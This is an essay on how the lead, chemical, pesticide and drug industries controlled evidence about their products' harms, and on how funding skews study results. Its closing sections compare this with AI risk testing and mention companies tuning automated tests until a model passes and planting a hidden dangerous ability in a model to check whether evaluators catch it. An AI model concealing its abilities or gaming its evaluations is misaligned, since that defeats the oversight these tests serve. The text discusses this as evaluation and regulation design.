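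In late October 1924, five of the 49 workers at a Standard Oil tetraethyl lead plant in New Jersey died and 35 others became severely ill, many with hallucinations. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines released preliminary findings that the public was in little danger. New York City, Philadelphia and several states banned leaded petrol anyway, and scientists at Harvard and Yale criticised both the study and its funding.

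### The 1925 conference and Kehoe's rule

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, and on 20 May the Surgeon General brought the companies, health experts and trade unions together in Washington. A DuPont manager told them that the company's long record with explosives and other dangerous chemicals gave it "a right to a conviction" about whether workers could make the additive safely. This appeal to a track record was reasonable, and David Edsall, a Harvard dean with years of experience of lead poisoning, agreed that factories could make the additive reasonably safely. But DuPont's record was not evidence of what would happen to people breathing exhaust fumes, which was what worried Edsall. Joseph Aub, also of Harvard, estimated that treating all American petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead over the country each year.

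The industry's main scientific witness was Robert Kehoe, a young physician at the University of Cincinnati whom GM had hired the year before to investigate the illnesses at its plant in Dayton, Ohio. Kehoe promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard to the public, the companies would stop selling leaded petrol "from that moment". Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a valuable material on the basis of opinions. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of 'Show Me the Data'*, argues that this principle delayed controls on environmental lead for nearly four decades. It was also effective boundary-work, because it treated the industry's claims as fact and its critics' claims as opinion. Most of the data at the conference did come from the companies or from studies they had funded.

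The rule gave the two sides very different tasks, although it sounds even-handed. Edsall thought the only way to measure the hazard was to carefully observe a very large number of people while leaded petrol was in general use. So proving harm meant first exposing the public, then finding someone to pay for years of research. Until somebody finished the proof, the companies could go on selling leaded petrol whether or not it was harmful.

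M. de M. Touart, a doctor who had treated poisoned workers, proposed the reverse of Kehoe's rule, which was to keep leaded petrol off the market until someone proved it was not poisonous. This rule also has a serious problem. As a defender of lead pointed out in 1975, nobody can ever be certain that a substance is absolutely safe, and a society that demanded such proof would give up many useful things. Neither rule specifies who gathers the evidence or how long everyone waits for it, and in 1925 those questions turned out to matter more than the burden of proof.

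Private letters show that some of lead's public defenders were less sure than they sounded. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who studied the additive for Ethyl, wrote confidentially nine days before the conference that he was convinced there was some hazard. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to Ethyl, had written an unsigned editorial for the *American Journal of Public Health* that relayed reports of "complete safety" for the public. In private he sympathised with a colleague's view that lead did not belong in the human body, but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Hayhurst may have sincerely believed that the benefits justified the risk, but his readers received this value judgement as a finding about health.

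The companies were also not fully frank about alternatives. In April 1925 Midgley said that no other known material could reduce engine knock as lead did. Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, found that Midgley had told fellow engineers in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and had called alcohol the fuel of the future in internal memos. Cost was a real obstacle, since Midgley estimated that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. The companies could therefore have defended lead as the cheapest option instead of presenting it as the only one.

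### A laboratory with no rivals

The conference asked for an expert committee, which had about seven months for its work. The committee arranged a study of 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It relied partly on an Ethyl laboratory test in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. According to Kovarik, one member used the test to estimate that traffic would add 0.02 micrograms of lead to each cubic metre of air. By the 1960s city air held more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, although much of the increase came from growth in traffic.

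The committee knew its study was too short. It warned that longer use might cause chronic disease in susceptible people and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress never did, and Kehoe wrote that the studies should continue at the industry's expense. Ethyl, GM and DuPont gave an initial $130,000 for a laboratory he directed in Cincinnati. The university paid him a dollar a year and the industry paid the rest of his salary. *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of research on childhood lead poisoning, reports that he was also Ethyl's medical director until 1958.

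Kehoe told the university's president that his laboratory was the only source of new information on safe levels of lead, and that its conclusions had wide influence in America and abroad. He seems to have been right about its influence. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, a chapter by Needleman and Gee for the European Environment Agency, reports that in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Ethyl's competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was "entirely safe" for motorists and the public. The order enforced the industry's judgement ten years after the government's own committee had said that the question was still open.

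### Why Kehoe's comparison groups misled him

Researchers find out whether a job exposes people to lead by comparing workers who do it with people who don't. The comparison only works if the second group has little lead from other sources. Kehoe used at least three comparison groups, all of which had a lot of lead from other sources.

One of Robert Kehoe's control groups consisted of workers at the Dayton plant who didn't handle tetraethyl lead but worked in the same contaminated buildings. For the 1925 conference, he used men from an employment agency in Columbus, Ohio, where nobody had sold leaded petrol, but they had grown up with lead paint, pipes and solder. When critics objected to his controls, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City, far from any factory. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, reports that the villagers cooked and ate from pottery that contained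 lead. Kehoe measured the lead in the dishes but dismissed it.

In 1925 he presented stool samples from ten men exposed to leaded petrol and ten men from Columbus. The exposed men's samples averaged 1.57 milligrams of lead per 100 grams, about 20% more than the Columbus men's 1.30. The table below uses invented units to show how such a result can arise. It assumes that ordinary life had already raised everyone's lead to 100 times the natural level, roughly what later research suggested.

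| | Natural lead | Lead from paint, pipes, food and dishes | Lead from leaded petrol | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in an uncontaminated world | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Comparison group | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Exposed group | 1 | 99 | 20 | 120 |

A researcher who sees only the last two rows finds lead in everybody and concludes that 100 is the normal human level. The exposed group, at 120, then looks only slightly above normal. But leaded petrol alone has added 20 times the natural amount, which is in the first row. Lead in the air, instruments and chemicals of Kehoe's laboratory made the problem worse by raising every reading, so the groups looked more alike.

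Kehoe argued that because this level was "normal", the body must be able to cope with it. He fed volunteers measured amounts of lead and found that they eventually excreted about as much as they took in. But intake and excretion can balance even when the amount of lead in the body is harmful.

He also looked for the level at which adults became visibly ill, and put it at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. People below that level seemed healthy compared with those around them, who also carried a lot of lead. If lead had slightly lowered the intelligence of everyone in both groups, comparing them would not have revealed it. Researchers have since linked levels of 5 micrograms per decilitre or less to damage in children's brains.

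The critics in 1925 didn't fully see this. Aub and Edsall had found little or no lead in most people they tested, so they assumed Kehoe had made a technical mistake or overlooked some exposure. Another delegate said that if everyone carried lead, that was evidence of a serious hazard. Kehoe admitted his data weren't conclusive and said someone should carry the work further, and for the next forty years he did most of it himself.

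### Patterson's challenge

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, found a better comparison. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he kept finding far more of it in his samples than theory predicted. He traced the excess to contamination and built an ultra-clean laboratory to keep it out. To measure natural levels, he and his colleagues needed material that modern industry hadn't reached. They used ice from Greenland, tuna from deep in the Pacific and ancient mummies buried in sandy soil.

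In 1965 Patterson argued in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that the average American carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. He wanted scientists to call the levels they usually measured "typical" and keep "natural" for levels before human contamination. Kehoe, who reviewed the paper for the journal, called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it.

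Kehoe and Patterson both testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1966. Kehoe said that he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive", which was probably true. He also said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not increased despite the growth in traffic. Needleman argues that the lack of increase may have been an illusion, because the early samples came disproportionately from industrial sites. Patterson cited figures from a separate national network that showed lead rising in the same city.

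Patterson later told Needleman that people from Ethyl had tried to buy him with research money. He said that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that some of his university's trustees tried to have him fired. This is Patterson's own account, written in 1992, and the timing suggests retaliation but doesn't prove it. Needleman isn't a neutral historian either, because his research on lead and children's intelligence made him a target of the industry.

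Patterson's work helped to end the industry's control over the evidence, but commerce also played a part. In 1970 GM announced it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which leaded petrol ruins. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules to reduce lead in petrol on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson, who were mainly responsible for drafting the rules, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much they needed independent scientists. Between 1976 and 1980 the lead used in American petrol fell by half, and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%. Every country has now removed lead from petrol for cars, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*.

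### Vinyl chloride: a secret that producers shared

Manufacturers make PVC plastic from a gas called vinyl chloride. In 1970 Pierluigi Viola, a doctor at the chemical company Solvay, reported that rats breathing very high concentrations of it developed cancer. European producers then paid Cesare Maltoni, a cancer researcher in Bologna, to test lower doses. By late 1972 Maltoni had found angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer, in rats breathing 250 parts per million, half the legal limit in American workplaces.

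American producers had agreed, through their trade association, to keep the European results confidential in return for seeing them. Markowitz and Rosner describe the agreement in *Deceit and Denial* (2002), which is based partly on papers from a lawsuit over the death of a Louisiana chemical worker. In July 1973 the association's representatives met federal workplace safety researchers and didn't tell them about the liver cancers at 250 parts per million. An internal memo from earlier that year recorded a concern that silence could look like evidence of an illegal conspiracy. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich announced that workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma. The government soon cut the exposure limit from 500 parts per million to 1.

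Unlike Kehoe's studies, Maltoni's research was sound, and it reached the right conclusion while industry was funding it. For more than a year, the producers withheld that conclusion from the people who needed it.

### PFAS: forty years of papers from DuPont and 3M

PFAS are a large family of very long-lasting chemicals that manufacturers use in products such as non-stick pans and stain-resistant fabrics. In *The Devil They Knew* (2023), Gaber and colleagues analysed 39 documents from DuPont and 3M, dating from 1961 to 2006. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses, and advised handling them with extreme care. A 1970 memo described C8, a chemical used to make Teflon, as highly toxic when inhaled. In 1980 the companies learned that two of eight women who had worked with C8 while pregnant had babies with birth defects. In a 1981 memo,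 DuPont said it knew of no evidence that C8 caused birth defects.

Two cases among eight births are worrying but weak evidence, and DuPont could honestly have doubted that C8 was the cause. Saying there was no evidence at all would have been harder to justify. In 2005 DuPont agreed to pay more than $16 million to settle the EPA's complaint that the company had failed to report what it knew about C8's risks.

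The 39 documents came from a collection that began with the lawyer Robert Bilott's lawsuit against DuPont. They are good evidence of what particular people knew on particular dates, but much weaker evidence of what else the two companies discussed over those 45 years.

### Glyphosate: who wrote the review

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, which Monsanto developed. In 2000 Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* that concluded its expected use posed no health risk to people. Regulators and other scientists cited the review for years. In 2017, lawsuits by people with cancer made public a 2015 email from William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist. He suggested that company staff write a new paper and outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000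 review the same way.

The journal retracted the review in late 2025, eight years after the email became public. The journal's editor cited Monsanto employees' apparent role in writing the review and its reliance on unpublished Monsanto studies. The company has maintained that its staff didn't contribute enough to count as authors and that the review's acknowledgements disclosed their help.

The retraction doesn't settle whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it a probable carcinogen in 2015, while the EPA and European regulators have judged it unlikely to be one. Ghostwriting matters even if the review was right, because readers who thought it was the view of three independent experts gave Monsanto's opinion too much weight.

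### What these files can and can't show

Internal company documents are better than almost any other evidence at showing who knew about a danger and when. They can also show intent, if someone recorded it. Without them, it would be hard to tell a company that hid a danger from one that missed it. But a memo may record only one employee's view, and hindsight makes a correct warning stand out from the mistaken ones in the same archive. Motives can also be mixed. Howard (2011), reviewing *The Polluters*, a history of industrial pollution, describes many of the scientists who helped polluters as intelligent and often well-meaning people who thought they knew best.

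The papers can't show how common such behaviour is. Lawyers sue over products that seem to have hurt people, then search the files for the most damaging pages. A company that finds a danger and quietly withdraws the product rarely ends up in court. Suppose that 1,000 companies discover a hazard and 50 hide it. If lawsuits open the files of 40 that hid it and 5 that didn't, a historian who reads all the available files will find that 89% of those companies hid the hazard, although the true rate is 5%. The lead letters are a somewhat better sample because many come from government archives rather than from plaintiffs' lawyers, but historians still looked for them because they already knew how the lead case had turned out.

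Files can also make a company look better than it was, since careful companies may avoid creating the evidence. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta employees who say that company lawyers advised researchers not to collect sensitive data about children using Meta's virtual-reality products. The employees also say that Meta deleted evidence of harm, while Meta says that any deletions were to protect children's privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that leaks like these probably point to a much larger volume of suppressed research. They may be right, but the leaks can't establish that, for the same reason that lawsuits can't. Comparing sponsored and independent studies across a whole field, as researchers have done for the plastics chemical bisphenol A, is a better way to measure how widespread a bias is.

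### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI companies resemble the lead industry most in their control of the evidence. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that scientists at technology companies usually need permission to publish. An outside tester who needs a developer's approval to publish is in much the same position as the Bureau of Mines was in 1924.

AI companies could also repeat Kehoe's mistake with comparison groups. If a company tests whether its new model makes a dangerous task easier by comparing it only with models already on sale, each new model might look only slightly more dangerous than the last, even if the whole series has made the task far easier. The remedy is to use an uncontaminated baseline, as Patterson did. For AI, that could be people attempting the task without AI.

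Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, sees a version of Kehoe's rule in demands that policymakers wait for solid evidence of harm from AI while the companies control much of that evidence. She proposes requiring companies to register models, document risky behaviour and monitor their effects, which would produce evidence without first banning anything. In 1926 the committee on leaded petrol asked for similar continued study, but nobody outside the industry paid for it.

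The comparison is weakest on the companies' public statements. Chemical firms mostly denied that their products were dangerous, while the leaders of several AI companies have said publicly that theirs could be. Hiscott acknowledges this difference but notes that the warnings may also serve the companies' interests. The chemical files revealed that firms were more worried than they admitted, whereas AI companies' files might reveal that they are less worried than they claim. The AI files might also reveal a narrower form of the chemical firms' concealment, because a company can warn loudly about future AI while keeping quiet about a bad test result for the model it is selling now.

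No single researcher dominates research on AI risk the way Kehoe dominated research on lead. Several rival companies, many universities and a few government institutes study the risks, so one laboratory's mistake is less likely to go unchallenged for forty years. Patterson could measure lead without asking Ethyl because it had escaped into air, ice and blood. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model once it is on public sale, but a model that a company uses only internally leaves no comparable trace for them to sample.

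## Industry-funded and independent studies compared in medicine and toxicology

Internal files show what a few companies did. Researchers test whether industry money shifts results across a whole field by collecting studies of a class of products, sorting them by who paid, and counting how often the results favored the manufacturer. The field has a funding effect if industry-funded studies favor the manufacturer more often than independent ones do. Most of these comparisons are in medicine, where trial reports usually list their funding and trials of similar treatments are often alike enough to pool. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

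### Sponsored trials and the rest

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) is a review from Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, covering more than 8,000 trials, that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. In the table, a ratio of 1.27 means that sponsored studies were 27% more likely than the others to have the listed feature.

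| Feature of the study | Ratio, sponsored to other studies | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harm favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
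| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

If 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. The gap is modest, so a reader who knows who paid for a study should give a favourable result less weight but not ignore it. The row on harm is the most relevant to AI risk, but its evidence is very weak. It draws on only four papers, and the data are compatible with sponsored studies being anything from a third less likely than independent ones to make a product look safe to nearly three times as likely.

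The sponsored studies did better than the independent ones at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who gets which treatment, and about equally well at random assignment and follow-up. So a reader who checked a sponsored trial against the usual quality checklist would often find nothing wrong. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, said in an announcement from the University of Sydney (2017) that researchers have "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

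A funding effect can also arise without bias. Companies screen many compounds and usually pay for a large trial only when they expect it to succeed, while a university team may test a drug because doctors have doubts about it. Suppose that 64% of the drugs in company trials work, that 50% of the drugs in independent trials work, and that every trial's result is correct. Sponsored trials would then be 1.28 times as likely to favour the product, almost exactly the ratio that Lundh and colleagues found.

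Sponsors can also make a favourable result more likely by comparing a new drug with a placebo instead of the best existing treatment, or with too low a dose of a rival. The result could be accurate and still mislead a doctor choosing between the new drug and an existing one. Counting favourable results doesn't show whether sponsors chose easy comparisons or honestly selected promising drugs to test. The lower agreement between results and conclusions in industry-funded studies is harder to explain innocently, because testing a promising drug doesn't give anyone a reason to write a conclusion that the data don't support.

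A more recent count, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, included 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials that industry alone funded and in 80% of the 106 that had other funders too. Favourable results were therefore 1.15 times as common in the first group, though the paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9, which can be misread as almost three times as common. Successful trials probably attract more citations, so both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general.

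Researchers can rule out some of the innocent explanations by comparing studies of the same product or by obtaining every trial a company ran. Toxicologists did the first for bisphenol A, and a group led by a former drug reviewer did the second for antidepressants.

### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard plastic and the lining of food cans. It imitates the hormone oestrogen, and small amounts leak into food. The EPA set the safe dose at 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight a day. *Large effects from small exposures* (vom Saal and Welshons, 2006) explains that the agency calculated this dose without testing it. The agency took the lowest dose that earlier studies had tried, 50 milligrams, which had caused harm, and divided it by 1,000. In 1997 Frederick vom Saal's laboratory at the University of Missouri reported that doses below the official safe level changed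 the development of mouse foetuses.

By the end of 2004, 115 animal studies of low doses of bisphenol A had been published. In this dispute, a low dose meant anything below the old 50-milligram figure. Vom Saal and Hughes (2005), in *An extensive new literature concerning low-dose effects of bisphenol A*, sorted the studies by funding. Of the 104 government-funded studies, 94 (90%) reported significant effects, while none of the 11 industry-funded studies did. The effects included changes in organs, hormones and behaviour, so people who summarise the result as "90% found harm" overstate it.

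All the studies tested the same chemical, so the gap can't be due to industry having a better candidate. Chance is also a poor explanation. If each industry study had had the same 90% likelihood of finding an effect, the odds against all 11 finding nothing would be more than a billion to one. That calculation assumes the studies were independent, when several shared authors, methods or types of animal, but shared methods would themselves be an explanation for the gap.

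Vom Saal and Hughes thought the methods were at fault. Many of the studies that found no effect used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen. According to *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* (Myers, vom Saal and colleagues, 2008), these rats need more than 100 times the dose of synthetic oestrogen in a contraceptive pill to show the effects in question. A researcher can detect this insensitivity by including a positive control, a group of animals given a substance known to have the effect. If those animals don't react either, the experiment couldn't have detected the effect.

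Two industry studies did include a positive control, but it failed. A panel convened by the US National Toxicology Program noticed that even the untreated mice in one of them had unusually large prostates, and suggested that something in the feed might already have stimulated all the animals as far as possible. Robert Kehoe's studies of lead had the same flaw, since his comparison groups had already absorbed lead.

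The government-funded studies also had weaknesses. Vom Saal had started the dispute and was counting his own laboratory's experiments among the 94. Journals also tend to prefer positive findings, so academics who found no effect may not have published, which would make the 90% too high. A 2024 review, *Impact of Bisphenol A and its alternatives on oocyte health*, looked at eight academic studies that reported adverse effects. The US food and drug regulator, the FDA, had assessed all eight and discounted seven, for reasons such as unclear reporting, fewer than three doses or fewer than ten replicates. Tyl, who had led some of the criticised industry-funded studies, argued in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009) that exploratory research and standardised safety tests have different roles.

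Later experiments didn't end the argument. Scientific American's *New BPA Experiment Finds No Low-Dose Effects* describes one in which the control animals were contaminated, so the two sides disagreed about whether the result meant anything. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake for BPA by a factor of 20,000, and other experts objected. *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A* (Leist, Buettner and colleagues, 2024) calls for criteria to decide which studies should count. The funding effect in BPA research was real and very large, but judging which side had the better tests required specialists, and they still disagree.

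### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

The antidepressant study avoids this difficulty because it compares companies' trials with the published versions of the same trials. Erick Turner had been a medical reviewer at the FDA, which receives the results of every trial a company runs to get a drug approved. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, covering 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, if they couldn't find one, asked the company.

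| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive, against the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

The FDA judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51%. Only one of the 23 unpublished trials was positive, so the share among published trials was higher, at 37 of 51, or 73%. The journal articles also presented 11 trials as positive that the FDA had not judged positive, so a doctor reading them would have counted 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%. Unpublished trials and misleading articles each account for about half of the increase from 51% to 94%.

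The rewording changed which result counted. Before a trial starts, the company tells the FDA which measure will decide whether the drug worked. In all 11 cases the drug failed on that measure, and the article highlighted another where it had done better. Nine of the articles left out the original measure. With enough measures, even a useless drug will usually look good on one. If it is tested on ten unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there's a 40% chance of at least one "significant" difference.

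The selection also made the drugs look stronger. A drug's effect size is the difference between the average results of the drug and placebo groups, divided by how much individual patients vary. The overall effect size was 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher than the 0.31 in the FDA's data. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. All 12 drugs still beat placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so the companies were right that their drugs worked but overstated how well.

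Companies had sponsored all of the trials, including those in the FDA's more accurate record. Company scientists can evidently produce reliable evidence about their own products when someone else sets the question in advance and sees every result. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had held back the missing trials or journals had rejected them. One of Turner's co-authors, Robert Rosenthal, had coined the term "file drawer problem" in 1979 for researchers' tendency to publish positive results and leave the rest unpublished (Sparks 2009, *Prying Open the File Drawer*).

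Nobody could have measured this bias from the journals alone. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which extended the comparison to 105 trials, points out that without the FDA's reviews, readers could not have known that the reworded trials had failed by their original standard. The bias also occurs outside antidepressant research, since *Reporting bias in medical research* collected examples from 40 medical conditions.

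Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four newer drugs. Of the trials that weren't positive, companies had published 47% in a way that agreed with the FDA, up from 11% for the older drugs. The effect size was inflated by half as much as before. New rules probably helped. From 2005 leading medical journals refused to publish trials that hadn't been registered in advance, and in 2007 Congress required public registration of many trials. But these drugs had also attracted lawsuits and bad publicity, so companies might have become more open anyway.

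Even for newer drugs, much of the evidence can be missing from journals. The FDA judged two of vilazodone's seven trials positive and five negative, but journals published only the two positive ones. If a drug does nothing and each trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring it, two trials out of two will succeed about 0.06% of the time, while at least two out of seven will succeed 1.2% of the time, about 20 times as often. Low doses may explain some of vilazodone's failures, since three of the five failed trials used only doses of 20 milligrams or less, while the successful ones used 40. Doctors relying on journals couldn't weigh this evidence as the FDA could when it approved the drug.

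### How a regulator checks evidence it didn't produce

The FDA leaves most drug trials to the companies, but it can still judge the results independently because of what it requires before and after each trial. A company must register with the agency every trial it intends to use in an application and state in advance how it will collect and analyse the data. Afterwards it hands over the raw data and its own report, and FDA statisticians rerun the analysis.

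Reanalysis can overturn a company-funded conclusion without a new experiment. In one industry-funded study, rats were given one of five doses of BPA in their drinking water, and the researchers concluded that it had no effect on the prostate. According to vom Saal and Welshons, the National Toxicology Program's panel reanalysed the results before publication and found significantly larger prostates at three of the doses. The researchers still published their original conclusion. It was open to debate, since one of the middle doses had shown no effect, but people who read only the article wouldn't have known that.

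In the 1970s, federal investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the largest private testing laboratories in the United States, had faked results. Myers and colleagues report that the EPA told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 of the laboratory's tests, and that the fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the country. In 1983, three men from the laboratory were convicted of doctoring data and went to prison. The FDA had issued rules called Good Laboratory Practice in 1978, covering matters such as equipment, written protocols, inspections and the storage of raw data, and the EPA followed in 1983.

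Good records make fraud harder, but they don't make a test more sensitive. The rules don't require a laboratory to use a suitable strain of rat or an up-to-date method. Myers and colleagues complain that American and European regulators relied mainly on a few industry-funded BPA studies that followed the rules, and gave little weight to hundreds of academic studies that didn't. Many of these critics had done academic BPA research themselves, but they are right that regulators treated a guarantee that a laboratory did what it said as evidence that its methods were suitable.

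The FDA's strongest power is its ability to refuse approval. Since 1962, American law has required companies to provide substantial evidence that a new drug works before they can sell it. A company that withholds data risks losing the product, so it has a much stronger reason to cooperate than if the FDA could only ask. The law also makes the company responsible for gathering the evidence and keeps the drug off the market until it has done so. Neither point was settled in the dispute over leaded petrol.

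The FDA's system for reviewing drugs has weaknesses. Since 1992 companies have paid the FDA fees to review their applications, and the fees now cover more than half the cost of its work on human drugs. A company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the FDA loses little money by refusing any one drug. But Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, after the agency and the industry negotiate its terms. Those terms have included deadlines for reviews. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The fees also pay for more reviewers, however, and patients get effective drugs sooner.

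The public also sees less trial data than the regulator does. The antidepressant data that the FDA released on request for *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* lacked key results for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo significantly. Enforcement of the 2007 law has also been weak. Turner and colleagues note that by 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trials uncollected.

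Approval trials often miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only a 26% chance of including even one case. Regulators therefore have to keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

### Which safeguards need an agreed test

Drug regulators can draw on decades of agreement about how to run a trial. In depression research, for example, companies compare a drug with a placebo, measure symptoms on standard scales and use familiar statistical methods. AI risk assessment still has few settled methods.

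Some of the safeguards would work even if experts thought the tests were poor. An AI company could register its tests in advance, keep complete records and give a regulator the raw transcripts. Registration would expose missing results and show whether the company had changed its criteria. No regulator holds a complete list of the tests that a leading AI company has run, so nobody can check the published results against one, as Turner and colleagues did for antidepressants. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same problem in research on social media. Facebook employees published a study of a measure that seemed to reduce hate speech, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the measure was the company's first attempt or just the first to look successful.

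Registration would be easier to evade in AI than in medicine. A drug trial needs hundreds of patients and many doctors, so it is difficult to practice one in secret. An AI company can run an automated test in an afternoon, adjust it until the model passes, and register only the final version. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that technology companies can refine a study's design in private before they declare it publicly. The rules would have to cover preliminary runs too, or the regulator would have to keep its own tests that the company hadn't seen.

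Researchers also have to agree on what counts as a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak statistical standard in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being, while a study of its possible effects on the 2020 election used a much stricter one. In the election study, people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump. This result met the usual standard, but not after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had examined. The correction was good practice, but a company can look careful in every study and still make benefits easier to find than harms by applying different standards to each.

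Positive controls check whether a test can detect a known problem, so they would be especially useful while the methods are unsettled. Researchers could train a model to have a dangerous ability and hide it, then give the model to the company's testers without telling them. If the testers cleared it, their clean results for other models would be weak evidence of safety, just as a BPA study that found no harm was weak evidence if its rats didn't respond to oestrogen. People would only have to agree on one known case, which is much easier than agreeing on a complete method.

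A regulator most needs an agreed test when it refuses a product because of its risk. If it rejects a drug, it can point to a failed trial on a measure the company accepted beforehand. Rejecting an AI model on a disputed test would be harder to defend, and approving one might lend the regulator's authority to a test that couldn't have found the danger. The regulator could still refuse a model on simpler grounds, such as missing records, undisclosed tests or a failed positive control. Waiting for a standard method would delay even these checks. Adopting one too early is also risky because, as with BPA, regulators can go on trusting an insensitive test for years when it is the official one.

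## Counts of who produces and pays for AI and technology research

Researchers have counted who has the computers and staff to do AI and technology research, who pays for the papers, and whose papers other people cite. They can't compare findings by funder, as researchers have done with drug trials, because AI risk research has no large set of similar studies. The counts measure the companies' means of getting people to believe them, but not whether the companies are right.

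### Computing power, data and staff

Training a modern AI model takes data, chips and skilled people. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson compared companies with universities on all three in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 article in *Science*. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* gives their main figures.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
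|---|---|---|
| AI PhDs whom companies recruited | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Largest AI models that companies built | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Benchmarks on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Money explains much of the change. US federal agencies spent or planned to spend $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Canada's national computing service for academics could meet only about 20% of academics' demand for the chips used in AI.

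Universities were still doing much of the AI research in 2020, when 62% of the conference papers had no company author, but they had almost stopped building the largest models. An academic who wants to know how such a model behaves usually has to study one that a company built.

In many fields, universities do the basic research and companies apply it, so the public can consult experts outside the companies. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that AI research is not divided this way. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and companies put it into their own models almost immediately.

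These figures are old for a fast-moving field, and a model's size is only a rough guide to its abilities. Thompson's research group at MIT takes grants from Microsoft and IBM, among others, so companies help fund research on company dominance.

### Who pays the academics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) checked whether each of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever won a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

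| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

The 58% for ethics leaves out 16 professors whose websites didn't give enough information. If none of them had company funding, the share would be 39%, and if all of them did, it would be 71%. The share was also 58% for AI professors in general, so the table provides no evidence that the companies singled out ethicists.

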